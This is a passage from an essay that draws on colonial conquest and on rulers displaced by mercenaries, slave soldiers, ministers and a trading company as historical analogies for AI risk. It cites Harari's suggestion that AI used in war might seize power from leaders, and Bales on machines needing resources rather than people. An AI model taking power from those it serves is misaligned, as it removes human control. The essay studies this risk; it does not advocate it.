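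The Tlaxcalans had to keep campaigning for these privileges. Around 1552 the town council commissioned the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted history of the alliance. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* interprets it as part of the council's lobbying of the king. *Privilege Campaigning in Tlaxcala* describes repeated petitions from people who felt that Spain had not rewarded them. The campaign went on for centuries, and a document in the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* records Tlaxcalan privileges between 1732 and 1808. The special status ended soon afterwards, when Mexico became independent and abolished separate legal categories for native people.

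Cooperation gained the Tlaxcalans nearly three hundred years of better treatment within the Spanish empire, but not the independence they had fought to defend. Fearon's commitment problem helps explain why Spain broke its larger promises, since nobody could punish it once Tenochtitlan had fallen. Spain kept some smaller promises partly because it still needed soldiers, and Tlaxcalans fought for it in Guatemala and later in the Mixtón War of 1540–1542, a native uprising in western Mexico.

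The privileges were valuable partly because most native people lacked them, so it is unclear whether every people in Mexico could have gained by following Tlaxcala's example. Friendship with Spain also did not protect anyone from infection. Koch and colleagues cite an estimate that the epidemic of 1545–1548 killed 80% of Mexico's native population.

### How many died, and from what

Koch and colleagues estimated the losses across the whole of the Americas. They collected 119 published estimates of regional populations in 1492 and combined them in every possible way, without judging which were more reliable. The median result was 60.5 million people, and half of the results lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. By 1600 about 6 million remained, a decline of 54.5 million, or 90%. Not all of this decline was due to deaths, because birth rates fell too.

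Their range for the decline, 87 to 92%, looks more precise than the evidence permits. It includes the uncertainty about the population in 1492 but assumes a fixed population of 6 million in 1600. Published estimates of the later population range from 4.5 to 14.4 million, although some are for dates as late as 1700. Using those estimates with the same range for 1492 would give a decline of 68 to 94%.

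Regional figures are firmer where Spanish officials took censuses. Central Mexico may have had 20 million people before the conquest, but had 2.7 million in 1568. The population of the Inca heartland fell from perhaps 9 million to about 670,000 in 1620. Estimates for the Caribbean vary widely, from 60,000 to 8 million people for the island of Hispaniola alone. In 2021 Daniel Fernandes and colleagues used ancient DNA to estimate that only 10,000 to 50,000 people had lived on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. A Spanish census counted 60,000 on Hispaniola in 1508, so one of the figures must be wrong. A lower starting population would reduce the estimated death toll without changing the number of survivors.

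Koch and colleagues attribute most deaths to epidemics. A new disease typically killed about 30% of a population with no previous exposure, and at least eight major diseases arrived. If eight diseases each killed 30% of those still alive, about 6% of the population would remain (0.7⁸). The conquest also made the diseases deadlier. Spaniards forced people to move and to work, crops failed because too few healthy people could tend them, and the sick had nobody to nurse them. Researchers have found no evidence that inherited vulnerability made the epidemics worse. Because hunger, forced labour and infection acted together, nobody can assign each death to one cause. On Hispaniola, most of the native population was already gone when smallpox arrived in 1518.

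Killing and dispossession played a larger part in Tasmania. Estimates of its Aboriginal population when British colonists arrived in 1803 run from about 3,000 to 15,000, with most towards the lower end. In the Black War (mid-1820s to 1832), colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people and lost more than 200 of their own. Sheep farmers had taken the hunting grounds, and sealers and settlers had abducted women, which reduced births. Historians disagree about how many people disease had killed before the war, because few colonists recorded such deaths. In the 1830s the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where respiratory infections killed most of them. Only 47 were alive in 1847. Thousands of Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal people, many through women who had lived with sealers.

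The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had given up war centuries before outsiders reached them. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived on a European ship with guns, clubs and axes. The Moriori numbered roughly 1,700. Their elders decided to keep their law against killing and offer to share the islands, but the newcomers attacked before they could make the offer. They killed between 200 and 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive. Most of the others had died of disease, overwork and what the survivors called despair, and their masters had forbidden them to marry one another. The two peoples had common ancestors, so the newcomers' advantage was little more than muskets and experience of war, which shows that one group can destroy another without being much more capable.

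Māori did better against the British than Aboriginal Australians did, although both lost most of their land and many of their people. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* attributes the difference partly to bargaining strength. Māori had bought firearms, built strong fortifications, and had chiefs the British could negotiate with. The British signed the Treaty of Waitangi with many of those chiefs in 1840, but treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody. Timing also helped, because by 1840 the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become a scandal in Britain.

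### Losing a way of life

Many communities that survived could not go on living as they had. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho suggests that the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism is the closest precedent for the worst that AI might do. He describes an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which a small human elite owns the machines and does not need anyone else's work. He does not expect machines to seize power.

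Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their parents, and attacked religious rituals, traditional livelihoods and political institutions. Young people had fewer adults to learn from, and addiction and other social problems spread. Many communities could neither keep up their old practices nor find a place in the new economy.

Carvalho thinks AI could start a similar spiral through education because young people avoid training for work they expect to disappear, as Kulveit and colleagues noted. If a program improves from beating half of all human programmers to beating 85% of them, many students might give up programming. The same program might then beat 95% of the next generation without improving further. Later students would have fewer skilled adults to imitate. The decline can also spread between subjects, because practice at one demanding task helps people learn others.

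The spiral is plausible, but colonial history is weak evidence for it. Governments broke up indigenous communities by force, and in many places epidemics had already killed the people who would have taught the young. Students who decide against a programming course still have their families, their land and their language. Restall also counts the total collapse of native society among the myths he rejects. As Dyck summarises him, native communities lost huge numbers of people, but not all were destroyed and they did not become aimless. Tlaxcala's council was still arguing its case before the king a generation after the conquest. Carvalho's comparison fits best where authorities removed children, since that directly separated the generations.

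### States that kept their independence

Some states, such as Japan, met much stronger powers and were not conquered. Dutch traders warned the Japanese government that American warships were coming before Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. Japanese officials also knew that Britain had recently defeated China. They chose to sign treaties that opened ports, limited import duties and let foreigners be tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. After a change of government in 1868, Japan sent leaders abroad to study, hired foreign experts, conscripted an army, abolished the privileges of the samurai and built a modern navy. It ended the consular courts in 1899, defeated Russia in 1905 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it ruled Taiwan and Korea as colonies.

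Siam, now Thailand, relied more on concessions. In 1855 it accepted a British treaty that capped import duties at 3% and exempted British subjects from its courts. Kings Mongkut and Chulalongkorn hired foreign advisers, centralised the administration and played Britain off against France. They also gave up land, including most of what is now Laos, western Cambodia and four Malay states. It helped that Britain and France each preferred a weak neighbour to a shared border, and in 1896 they agreed to leave central Siam alone.

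Ethiopia fought Italy's attempt to control it. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy whose Italian text made his country a protectorate, while the Amharic text merely allowed him to use Italian diplomats. The Treaty of Waitangi had a similar flaw, since its English version gave up far more sovereignty than the Māori one. Menelik had the means to insist on his version because he had bought modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy. At Adwa in 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence but kept its colony in neighbouring Eritrea. Forty years later it invaded again, using aircraft and poison gas, and occupied Ethiopia until 1941.

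All three governments learned about the newcomers before it was too late, acquired some of their weapons or methods, and stayed united enough to act as one state. These advantages did not guarantee independence. Burma bought steamships, built a telegraph and sent envoys to Europe, but Britain annexed the last of it in 1886. Madagascar had a European-style army and treaties with several powers, but France annexed it in 1896. A list of only the survivors would exaggerate how much good policy could achieve. The survivors also had decades to catch up and could buy the knowledge they lacked.

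### How the cases compare on the four outcomes

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, whose numbers fell by about 94% in less than thirty years, and Aboriginal Tasmanians had the worst survival rates. Losses across the Americas were proportionally similar but took longer. Some of these peoples came close to extinction, but all have living descendants. Many of the deaths in the Americas came from infections that nobody understood, so they are poor evidence of how a stronger party chooses to treat a weaker one. Tasmania and the Chatham Islands are better evidence.

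Living standards are harder to compare. Spain forced Andean villagers to work in the silver mines at Potosí, while survivors in parts of Mexico may eventually have earned higher wages because workers had become scarce. There are better data on long-run income under colonial rule, which is a separate question. Among the states that stayed independent, Japan grew much richer, but Siam and Ethiopia remained poor.

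These peoples differed greatly in legal standing and self-rule. Moriori were slaves until the 1860s, and in 1870 a court awarded more than 97% of their islands to the tribes that had conquered them. The Tlaxcalans had their own council and could petition the king. Māori had a treaty that the Crown often broke, but their descendants have used it in court. Japan and Siam lost some control over their courts and tariffs but later recovered it.

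Winning or losing did not always determine how much influence a people had over the future. Native people remained the majority in colonial Mexico and shaped its towns, its food and its form of Catholicism, so Carballo treats the colony as partly their creation. The last native speakers of the Moriori language died around 1900. Japan had more influence over its own future than any of the other societies did, and for several decades it also influenced the future of its neighbours.

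Conquest usually went badly for the weaker side, but how badly depended heavily on what the stronger side wanted. Spaniards wanted labour, tribute and soldiers, which required living people, while settlers in Tasmania wanted pasture and had little use for the people already on it. Bales identified the same danger in machines that need resources more than they need human work.

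## Colonial rule and later prosperity: the natural experiments

The Tlaxcalans and the Moriori lived through conquest, but most people in former colonies today were born after colonial rule ended. Economists have used data on income, schools and health to study whether that rule left places richer or poorer.

Comparing places that Europeans ruled with places that they did not is misleading, because Europeans chose where to rule. In India, for example, the British took the better farmland. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, found that districts under British officials had less barren land and received about 1,500 mm of rain a year, against about 1,080 mm in districts that Indian princes still governed. The British districts also had higher crop yields after independence, but the rain might explain that. Selection could also make colonial rule look more harmful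 than it was, if invaders mostly took places too poor to resist.

### Annexation by accident in India

Ideally, a researcher would assign foreign rule to places by lottery and compare how prosperous they later became. A few historical accidents came close to such a lottery. Economists call an accident of this kind an instrument if it changed who ruled a place, or for how long, and affected later prosperity only through that change. Records can show whether the accident changed who ruled or for how long. Nobody can prove that it didn't affect prosperity in some other way, so researchers look for signs that it did.

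Iyer's instrument is the death of a prince without a natural heir. Princes governed about 45% of colonial India's area and 23% of its people, while Britain controlled their defence and foreign policy. From 1848 to 1856 the British governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, refused to recognise adopted heirs and annexed some states whose princes had died without a natural one. Eight princes died this way in those years, and Britain kept four of their states, which covered 16 of the 20 modern districts in the eight states. It took only 18 of the other 161 districts that princes still governed in 1848.

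After allowing for geography, Iyer calculated that an heirless death raised a district's chance of coming under British rule by 67 percentage points. In 1981 and 1991 the share of villages with a good road was 13.4 points lower in districts where such a death had occurred. Because the death changed the ruler in only about two-thirds of cases, British rule itself must have had a larger effect:

effect of rule = difference in outcome ÷ difference in chance of rule = −13.4 ÷ 0.67 = −20 points.

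By the same method, British rule reduced the share of villages with a middle school by 9 points and the share with a small health centre by 5 points. Poverty in 1993 was 12 points higher, and in 1991 about 27 more infants died for every 1,000 born. Literacy was about the same. The British areas' advantage in crop yields was no longer statistically significant, as expected if the British had picked good land.

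A ruler's death without an heir might have done harm in other ways, for instance by starting a fight over the succession. Iyer checked this by looking at such deaths between 1858 and 1884, when Britain recognised adopted heirs again and no longer annexed states. The districts affected later had about as many roads, clinics and middle schools as others, which supports the method, although they had fewer primary schools. A greater weakness is that the results depend heavily on only four annexed states. The gaps also shrink a lot, though most do not disappear, when Iyer compares districts within the same modern Indian state.

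Iyer's evidence suggests that differences in accountability explain the gaps. Heavier British taxation does not, since the princes collected more tax per head. Britain reserved the right to depose princes who governed badly, and between 1858 and 1947 it did so in 21 of the 71 states she studied. Those 21 states were later no better supplied than the British districts, so the advantage came from the states whose princes had kept their thrones. A British official who performed badly usually just moved to another district. In 1936 two-thirds of district officers had been in their posts for less than a year, so they had little reason to start a school that would take ten years to show results.

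The effects eventually faded. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the comparison with newer censuses and concluded that the gaps had closed by 2001. That date is probably too early. The estimated gap in middle schools fell only from 8.8 points in 1991 to 8.0 in 2001, and it lost statistical significance mainly because the estimate had become less precise. By 2011 it was only 0.6 points, and the gap in roads had also closed. Iyer and Weir credit government programmes aimed at badly served areas, such as one in the 1970s that set out to put a primary school and safe water within a mile of every village.

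Incomes may be recovering more slowly. India has no good income figures for individual districts, so Jha and Talathi (2021), in *Impact of Colonial Institutions on Economic Growth and Development in India*, used satellite measurements of light at night instead. In 1993, directly ruled districts emitted 39% less light per person than districts that had been ruled by princes, or 47 to 49% less when Jha and Talathi used Iyer's instrument. The gap had narrowed but not closed by 2019. However, Iyer and Weir cite studies that found more private investment, more cooperation among citizens and less inequality between castes in directly ruled areas.

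### Islands and the wind

The best-known evidence in favour of colonial rule comes from small islands. In *Colonialism and Modern Income*, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2006) collected data on 80 of them in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans and used wind as an instrument for colonial rule. Sailing ships needed steady winds, so Europeans reached some islands early and often and neglected others. Guam lay on Spain's route from Mexico to the Philippines and became a watering stop, while Pohnpei, in calmer waters, saw few Europeans for centuries. Wind stopped mattering for trade once steamships arrived, so it should affect incomes today only through the islands' colonial history.

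Each additional century as a colony was associated with income about 41% higher in a simple comparison and 44% higher in Feyrer and Sacerdote's estimate using wind. (They took these percentages directly from logarithmic values, but a value of 0.44 means an increase of 55%.) Longer colonisation was also associated with lower infant mortality. Only the years after 1700 seemed to help. Feyrer and Sacerdote suggest that later colonisers treated people better and had better institutions to pass on, since parliaments, property rights and the rule of law had advanced in Europe.

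The size of the effect is uncertain. In a revised draft of *Colonialism and Modern Income* with 81 islands, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007) raised the wind-based estimate from 44% to 67% per century, while the plain comparison hardly changed. Such a large shift is a symptom of a weak instrument. The F statistic measures how well an instrument predicts the thing it stands in for. Economists usually want it to exceed 10, but here it was 6. The effect was still significant in a test designed for weak instruments, and the version they published in 2009 kept the main finding.

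The wind may also have helped islands directly. A port on a busy route could build up trade and contacts no matter who governed it, and these advantages could have lasted into the age of steam.

Geoff Bertram, an economist in New Zealand, found errors in the data in *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism* (Bertram, 2007). Ten of the 80 entries were Cook Islands, each listed with 13 years of colonial rule, although New Zealand's rule alone lasted from 1901 to 1965. Niue was listed with one year. The main island of American Samoa was listed with an income of $34,364 per person, when the usual figure is around $5,000. The sample also left out New Zealand, which had a fairly short colonial period and is rich, and Cape Verde and São Tomé, which had long ones and are poor. Bertram thought these errors and omissions might have produced part of the result.

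He offered another explanation for whatever link remains. A country may give more aid to islands it ruled for a long time, and islanders who went to its schools find it easier to emigrate there and send money home. Long colonial rule would then raise incomes today through a continuing tie to a rich country rather than through good institutions it left behind. Feyrer and Sacerdote did find that islands still under foreign sovereignty in 2000 were much richer than others. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier start to colonial rule still predicted higher income after they controlled for sovereignty in 2000.

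In a reply with the same title as Bertram's article, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007) defended the general use of islands to study differences in income, but this does not settle whether the figures for particular islands are right. They had already corrected the figure for Niue in their revised draft, which came out before Bertram's article. That draft still listed eleven islands with less than fifteen years of colonial rule, so it probably still had the wrong figure for the ten Cook Islands.

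Bertram thought the best support for the finding came from outside the islands. In a sample of developing countries on the mainland, Feyrer and Sacerdote again found income about 40% higher for each century of colonial rule. But they had no instrument for those countries, so they could not rule out that Europeans held on longest to the places with the best prospects.

### Forced labour in Peru, the Congo and Java

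Where a government treated people differently on each side of a boundary, researchers can compare villages just inside it with villages just outside. If the two sides were alike beforehand, later differences probably come from the treatment. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) makes this comparison for the mita, a system of forced labour that operated from 1573 to 1812. Spain required more than 200 native communities inside the boundary to send a seventh of their men at a time to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica, while communities outside it sent nobody.

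Much of the mita boundary followed the steep edge of the Andes, so people on either side lived at different altitudes and belonged to different ethnic groups. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up matched. Tax and population records from just before 1573 also show no difference between the two sides there. In 2001, nearly two centuries after the mita ended, households on the mita side consumed about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 points higher. The result for children is firmer, because the height records covered about four times as many districts as the household survey. Some men had fled to escape the draft, so part of the gap may reflect who left and who stayed. Iyer and Weir report that a 2023 study by Agüero and Campanario found an equally large gap in consumption twenty years later.

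Dell attributes the damage to differences in land ownership. In mita districts, Spain discouraged haciendas (large estates with their own labourers) because they would have competed with the mines for workers. After independence, Peru abolished the communal land ownership that had prevailed there but gave peasants no enforceable titles, and many lost their land. Hacienda owners in the exempt districts had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied for roads. The government broke up the estates in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads to reach markets.

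In India, by contrast, landlords seem to have held districts back. Crop yields stayed lower where the British had made landlords responsible for the land tax, and in 1988–2011 districts without such landlords still had yields about 20% higher. Much of the gap in night light also came from landlord districts. A powerful landlord may be better than no protection but worse than secure ownership, which would reconcile these results with the mita finding. Many Indian farmers outside the landlord system had an official record of their rights that served as a title, while peasants in the mita districts had little protection from anyone.

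Some of the most violent colonial extraction took place in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as a private possession from 1885 to 1908. He granted huge territories to rubber companies, which used armed guards and compliant chiefs to force villagers to meet quotas. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) compares people on either side of the concession borders, which officials had drawn with little knowledge of the land. People inside the former concessions now have less education, less wealth and worse health than those outside. Their chiefs provide fewer public services and are more likely to have inherited the post rather than won an election. Yet people there trust one another more and are more willing to share income, perhaps because they had to rely on each other.

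Forced labour did not always leave a place poorer. In the nineteenth century the Dutch made villagers on Java grow sugar cane and built factories to process it. Dell and Olken (2020), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared the areas around those factories with nearby sites equally suitable for a factory. According to Jha and Talathi's summary, areas near the old factories now have more industry, better infrastructure and education, and higher household consumption. Dell and Olken also compared the two sides of the boundary around each factory's supply area, and found more schools and more village-owned land on the side where the Dutch had forced people to grow cane. The comparison of factory sites assumes that the Dutch had no hidden reason to prefer the ones they picked.

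### Why some places ended up richer

Neither the Dutch in Java nor Leopold's companies in the Congo were trying to develop the place. The results differed partly because of what each produced. Sugar cane spoils soon after cutting, so the factories had to be near the fields, and they needed roads and railways to move the sugar out. Other businesses could use these after the Dutch left. Rubber companies needed little more than guards and collecting stations, and the silver mines were far from most of the villages the miners came from. Foreign rule was more likely to leave a place richer if the rulers could make money there only by building things that stayed useful.

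People also did better where somebody with influence had a reason to look after the area. In southern Peru this was the hacienda owner, and in princely India it was a ruler who could lose his throne. Neither had to be kind for people to benefit. Dell stresses that the landowners did not aim to make ordinary people prosperous, but they protected them from a harsher state and obtained roads as a by-product.

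Feyrer and Sacerdote found that islands where newcomers, including enslaved Africans, made up at least a tenth of the population at an early date are now about twice as rich as the others. Islands with more missionaries per head are also richer, probably because missionaries ran nearly all the schools. But settlers may have preferred promising islands, and differences in wind do not rule this out because they do not separate the effect of settlers from the effect of long rule.

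These explanations fit the cases, but researchers worked them out after seeing the results, and there are too few colonies to test them properly. The studies may also be less precise than they appear. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly showed that neighbouring places are so alike that randomly generated maps often "explain" modern incomes as well as real history does. Iyer's findings for India and Dell's for Peru are more convincing than most because both researchers checked their comparisons against other evidence, such as later deaths of Indian rulers without heirs and Peruvian tax records from before the mita.

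### Missing comparisons and missing people

None of these studies compares foreign rule with independence. The Indian study compares areas ruled by British officials with areas ruled by princes who answered to Britain. Spain ruled both sides of the mita boundary, Leopold ruled both sides of the concession borders, and the Dutch governed all the sites on Java. Tonga was the only one of Feyrer and Sacerdote's 80 islands that had never been a colony, so their study estimates the effect of a longer colonial period. A place could benefit from a third century of foreign rule even if the first two had left it worse off.

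Iyer says her results cannot show what India would have been like without colonial rule. The few states that stayed independent, such as Japan, are not a clean comparison either, because they reformed in response to the threat from the same European empires.

The studies also measure people alive today, who may not descend from the people the colonisers first ruled. Suppose 10,000 people live on an island on $1,000 a year each. Disease and forced labour kill 9,000 of them, and settlers arrive whose descendants earn $10,000. A study of present incomes would record a nearly tenfold gain, although the original inhabitants left few heirs to share it. Something similar happened in Jamaica, where no native people were left when Britain took the island from Spain in 1655.

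Feyrer and Sacerdote acknowledge that the total welfare of Pacific islanders since first contact may well be lower than it would otherwise have been, even if incomes are now higher. But population replacement does not fully explain the link between long colonial rule and higher income. The link also holds within the Pacific, where most native populations survived. On Guam, one of the more prosperous Pacific islands, 43% of people trace their ancestry to the original inhabitants, and in Tahiti 67% are Polynesian. In India and highland Peru, most residents descend from people who lived under colonial rule, so the comparisons there are better evidence of what happened to the families concerned.

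### What the studies imply for the four outcomes

Average income is a poor guide to survival because it is calculated only over the living. *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism* (2022), by Pim de Zwart and colleagues, found that death rates on Java rose where the Dutch demanded more forced labour. The same system left the factory areas richer. Average incomes would also hide the extra infant deaths in India's directly ruled districts in 1981 and 1991, more than thirty years after the British left.

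The evidence on living standards is mixed. People today are better off near the Javanese factories and probably on the long-ruled islands, but worse off in the mita districts and the rubber concessions. Direct British rule left Indian villages with fewer services for about half a century after independence. The favourable results are strong evidence against the idea that rule by a more capable outsider always ruins a place. They are weaker evidence that such rule helps, because they compare places that were all colonised, but in different ways or for different lengths of time.

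Prosperity and self-rule often did not go together. Feyrer and Sacerdote found no link between an island's income and how early it had an elected legislature. Islands that never became independent are richer on average, as Bertram and other island researchers had noticed before, though rich islands may have had less reason to seek independence. Their people have higher living standards than many independent islanders, but depend partly on a distant government for them. In the Congo, people ended up both poorer and less likely to have elected their chiefs.

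Foreign rulers also affected people long after their rule ended. A labour draft that Spain designed in the 1570s still affects what Peruvian families can buy. But later governments could undo some of the damage, and in India they largely did so for village schools and roads, because the British had left and Indian voters could choose a government that wanted to. The recovery is therefore evidence of what people can repair after they regain control, not of how they would fare if they never regained it.

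## Rulers displaced by their own soldiers, ministers and companies

Some rulers lost their power to people they had hired, promoted or licensed themselves. This is closer to "ceding" power than what happened to the Aztec and Inca emperors, who never chose to give Spaniards power over their subjects.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told how Vortigern, a fifth-century king of the Britons, brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people were weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari said that people understand this risk with human mercenaries, who have minds of their own, but that leaders who hope to have AI fight their wars hardly consider that it might take power from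 them.

### How much of the Vortigern story is true

Harari called the story "part myth, part history", and historians can confirm only a small part of it. The oldest account is a sermon by Gildas, a British cleric who probably wrote between 490 and 540. He blamed a council and a "proud tyrant" for inviting the Saxons in, and said the Saxons turned on their hosts after complaining about their rations. Scholars disagree about whether he named the tyrant, and even whether Vortigern existed. Bede, a monk writing two centuries later, gave the date as about 449 and named the Saxon leaders as Hengist and Horsa. Those names mean "stallion" and "horse", and most historians now regard both men as mythical. Still, an invitation of some kind is plausible, because Roman governments had often hired foreign troops.

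Ancient DNA makes it unlikely that a band of mercenaries took over. Gretzinger, Sayer and colleagues (2022), in *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool*, analysed 460 medieval skeletons, 278 of them from England. Northern Germany and Denmark accounted for about 1% of ancestry in Iron Age England, but 76% on average in the early medieval graves, most of which were in the south and east. Women had as much of this ancestry as men, and men buried with weapons were as likely to have local ancestry as immigrant ancestry. These results point to a large migration of men and women who mixed with the Britons. Mercenaries may have come first, but the story is weak evidence about what happens to rulers who hire them.

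### The slave soldiers of Egypt

Egypt is a much better documented case. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic world, many of them Turks from the steppe, converted them to Islam, trained them for years as cavalry and then freed them. These soldiers were called mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned". A mamluk arrived with no relatives or land in the country and depended on his master. To stop him from founding a dynasty, the state took back his land grant when he died, and his sons, who were born free, could not normally join the corps.

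Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, distrusted his relatives and bought large numbers of mamluks, or slave soldiers, housing up to a thousand of them on an island in the Nile. He died in November 1249, while a French crusade was advancing on Cairo. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death with the help of a few officials, and the mamluks led the defence that destroyed the crusading army and captured King Louis IX. By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived to claim the throne. He gave senior posts to his own followers and threatened his father's officers, who killed him on 2 May 1250.

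Al-Salih had delegated the defence of the state to these men, and by 1250 his family had no other force in Egypt that could match them. Turanshah might have survived if he had left them alone. But he faced the commitment problem that Fearon described. The officers knew that, whatever he promised during the war, he could dismiss them once the crusaders had gone.

The mamluks never rebelled against al-Salih himself. Their training had made them loyal to the man who bought and freed them, and to one another, but that loyalty did not pass to his heir. The mamluks had the same problem once they ruled. Shajar al-Durr married their commander Aybak, who became sultan, and had him strangled in 1257. According to LibreTexts' *The Mamluk Sultanate*, Aybak's son then had her beaten to death, and lost the throne two years later to Qutuz, another mamluk. Qutuz defeated a Mongol army in 1260, and his fellow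 commander Baybars murdered him within weeks. The regime lasted 267 years, but its 47 sultans ruled for less than six years each on average.

Mamluk rule had mixed results for ordinary Egyptians. The mamluks kept out the Mongols, who had sacked Baghdad in 1258, and Cairo became one of the largest and richest cities in the world. But after the Black Death reached Egypt in 1347, the system of land grants did lasting damage. Stuart Borsch's *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005) argues that English peasants gained higher wages because workers were scarce. Egypt's landholders, in his account, lived in the city and held their estates only for a time, and they extracted more from the surviving peasants and let the irrigation decay.

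The safeguard against hereditary wealth also weakened. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018) shows that land gradually moved out of temporary, revocable grants. Many commanders placed estates in religious endowments that could support their descendants.

### Kings and emperors who kept only the title

The Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany, lost their power more slowly. The mayor of the palace originally managed the royal household. Over time, mayors came to control the king's estates, and with them the gifts of land that kept nobles loyal, and later they led the army. They gained the most power when the king was a child, as several were after Dagobert I died in 639.

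In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald put his son on one of the Frankish thrones, but rival Franks captured and executed Grimoald. His nephew Pippin II defeated the main rival faction in 687. Royal courts still acted independently, and between 697 and 710 they ruled against two of Pippin's sons. When the king died in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel was secure enough not to appoint another. The kings' last chance to recover their power therefore probably passed between about 710 and 737, although nobody at the time could have named the year. In 751 Charles's son, also called Pippin, took the crown, claiming the pope's approval. He had the last Merovingian king, Childeric III, sent to a monastery after cutting off the long hair that marked his family.

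Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, portrayed the last Merovingians as idle kings who travelled by ox-cart and owned a single poor estate. He had good reason to make them look useless, and the court cases suggest that they mattered for longer than he admitted. The change of dynasty probably made little immediate difference to Frankish peasants, since most kept the same landlords.

Japan's emperors kept the throne but lost power to one family after another. In the ninth century the Fujiwara family began marrying its daughters to emperors and governing as regents for the children who inherited the throne. The imperial family recovered some power after 1086 because emperors who had abdicated could direct the government without a regent. But the court relied on provincial warriors to settle its disputes by force. In 1185 it let one of their leaders, Minamoto no Yoritomo, appoint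 stewards and constables across the country, which gave him influence over land and its income. In 1192 he became shogun, or supreme commander.

In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on warriors to overthrow the shogun's government. Most sided with the government, which had guaranteed their land. Within about a month it had taken Kyoto, the imperial capital, and it then exiled three retired emperors and seized some 3,000 estates. By then the shoguns had become figureheads too, with regents from the Hōjō family ruling for them. The emperor Go-Daigo overthrew the Hōjō in 1333, but Ashikaga Takauji, one of the generals who had helped him, soon drove him out and founded a new line of shoguns.

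Japan's imperial court became so poor that in 1500 it took more than a month to find the money for an emperor's funeral. Yet no shogun abolished the throne. The emperor was useful to the shoguns because he gave them their title, and without soldiers he posed little danger. Pippin, by contrast, no longer needed a Merovingian king once the Church could make his own rule look legitimate. In 1868 opponents of the last shogun restored imperial rule in the name of the emperor Meiji, who was 15, but they made most of the decisions themselves.

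Japanese commoners had little influence over any of these governments. As the Ashikaga shoguns lost control, civil war broke out in 1467 and lasted more than a century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, kept the peace for more than two centuries. The population grew from 12–18 million in 1600 to about 30 million in the 1720s, though peasants paid heavy taxes and still suffered famines.

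### The East India Company in Bengal

In Bengal, rulers gave power to a business, the English East India Company, which traded there under licence from the Mughal emperors and kept its own troops. In 1757 a group of Bengali nobles and bankers conspired with the Company to replace the nawab, the province's ruler, with one of themselves, Mir Jafar. He promised the Company more money than he could raise. The next nawab, Mir Qasim, tried to regain control. He built a modern army and abolished trade duties, which Indian merchants had to pay but the Company's merchants had avoided. In 1764 the Company defeated him and his allies, including the emperor Shah Alam II.

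In 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Indian rulers had lost their best chance to take back the powers they had delegated when they were defeated in battle the year before, so he was hardly free to refuse. The nawab remained responsible for the police and criminal courts but did not control the revenue. The Company did, and although it was formally the emperor's tax collector, in practice it answered to no one in Bengal. By 1772 it had cut the nawab's allowance from about 5.4 million rupees a year to 1.6 million, and it soon stopped paying the emperor.

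The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. William Hunter, a British official who studied the records a century later, found that the Company cancelled less than 5% of the land tax that year and added 10% for the next. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that at least a third of the people had died, which would mean about 10 million deaths. Yet the Company collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, because, in his words, the revenue was "violently kept up to its former standard". Modern estimates vary greatly, and William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) gives 1.2 million deaths.

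The Company did not cause the drought, and India had suffered famines under earlier rulers, but the Company's officers had unusually little reason to spare the peasants. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power, or a "stationary bandit", will protect the economy so that something is left to take later. *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, a Broadstreet blog post, contrasts this ruler with "roving bandits", who plunder for short-term gain. The Company meant to stay, but many of its officers hoped to make a fortune and go home.

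The Company also served the British state, which did regain control of it. In 1772 the Company nearly went bankrupt and asked for a loan of £1.4 million. Parliament granted the loan but passed a law to regulate the Company, put it under a government board in 1784, and ended its rule in India in 1858. Parliament could do this because the Company's directors lived in London, its charter expired unless Parliament renewed it, and it needed the money. Shah Alam had no comparable power over the Company. Parliament's control did little for Indians, who could not vote in parliamentary elections.

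### How often armed servants removed their rulers

These stories cannot show whether slave armies usually made rulers less secure. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares the reigns of Christian kings in western Europe and Muslim rulers. In the eighth century reigns were about equally long in the two regions, but European kings then began to last longer, partly because fewer were overthrown. According to Broadstreet, by the eighteenth century a Muslim ruler had nearly a 60% chance of being deposed, against about 30% for a European monarch.

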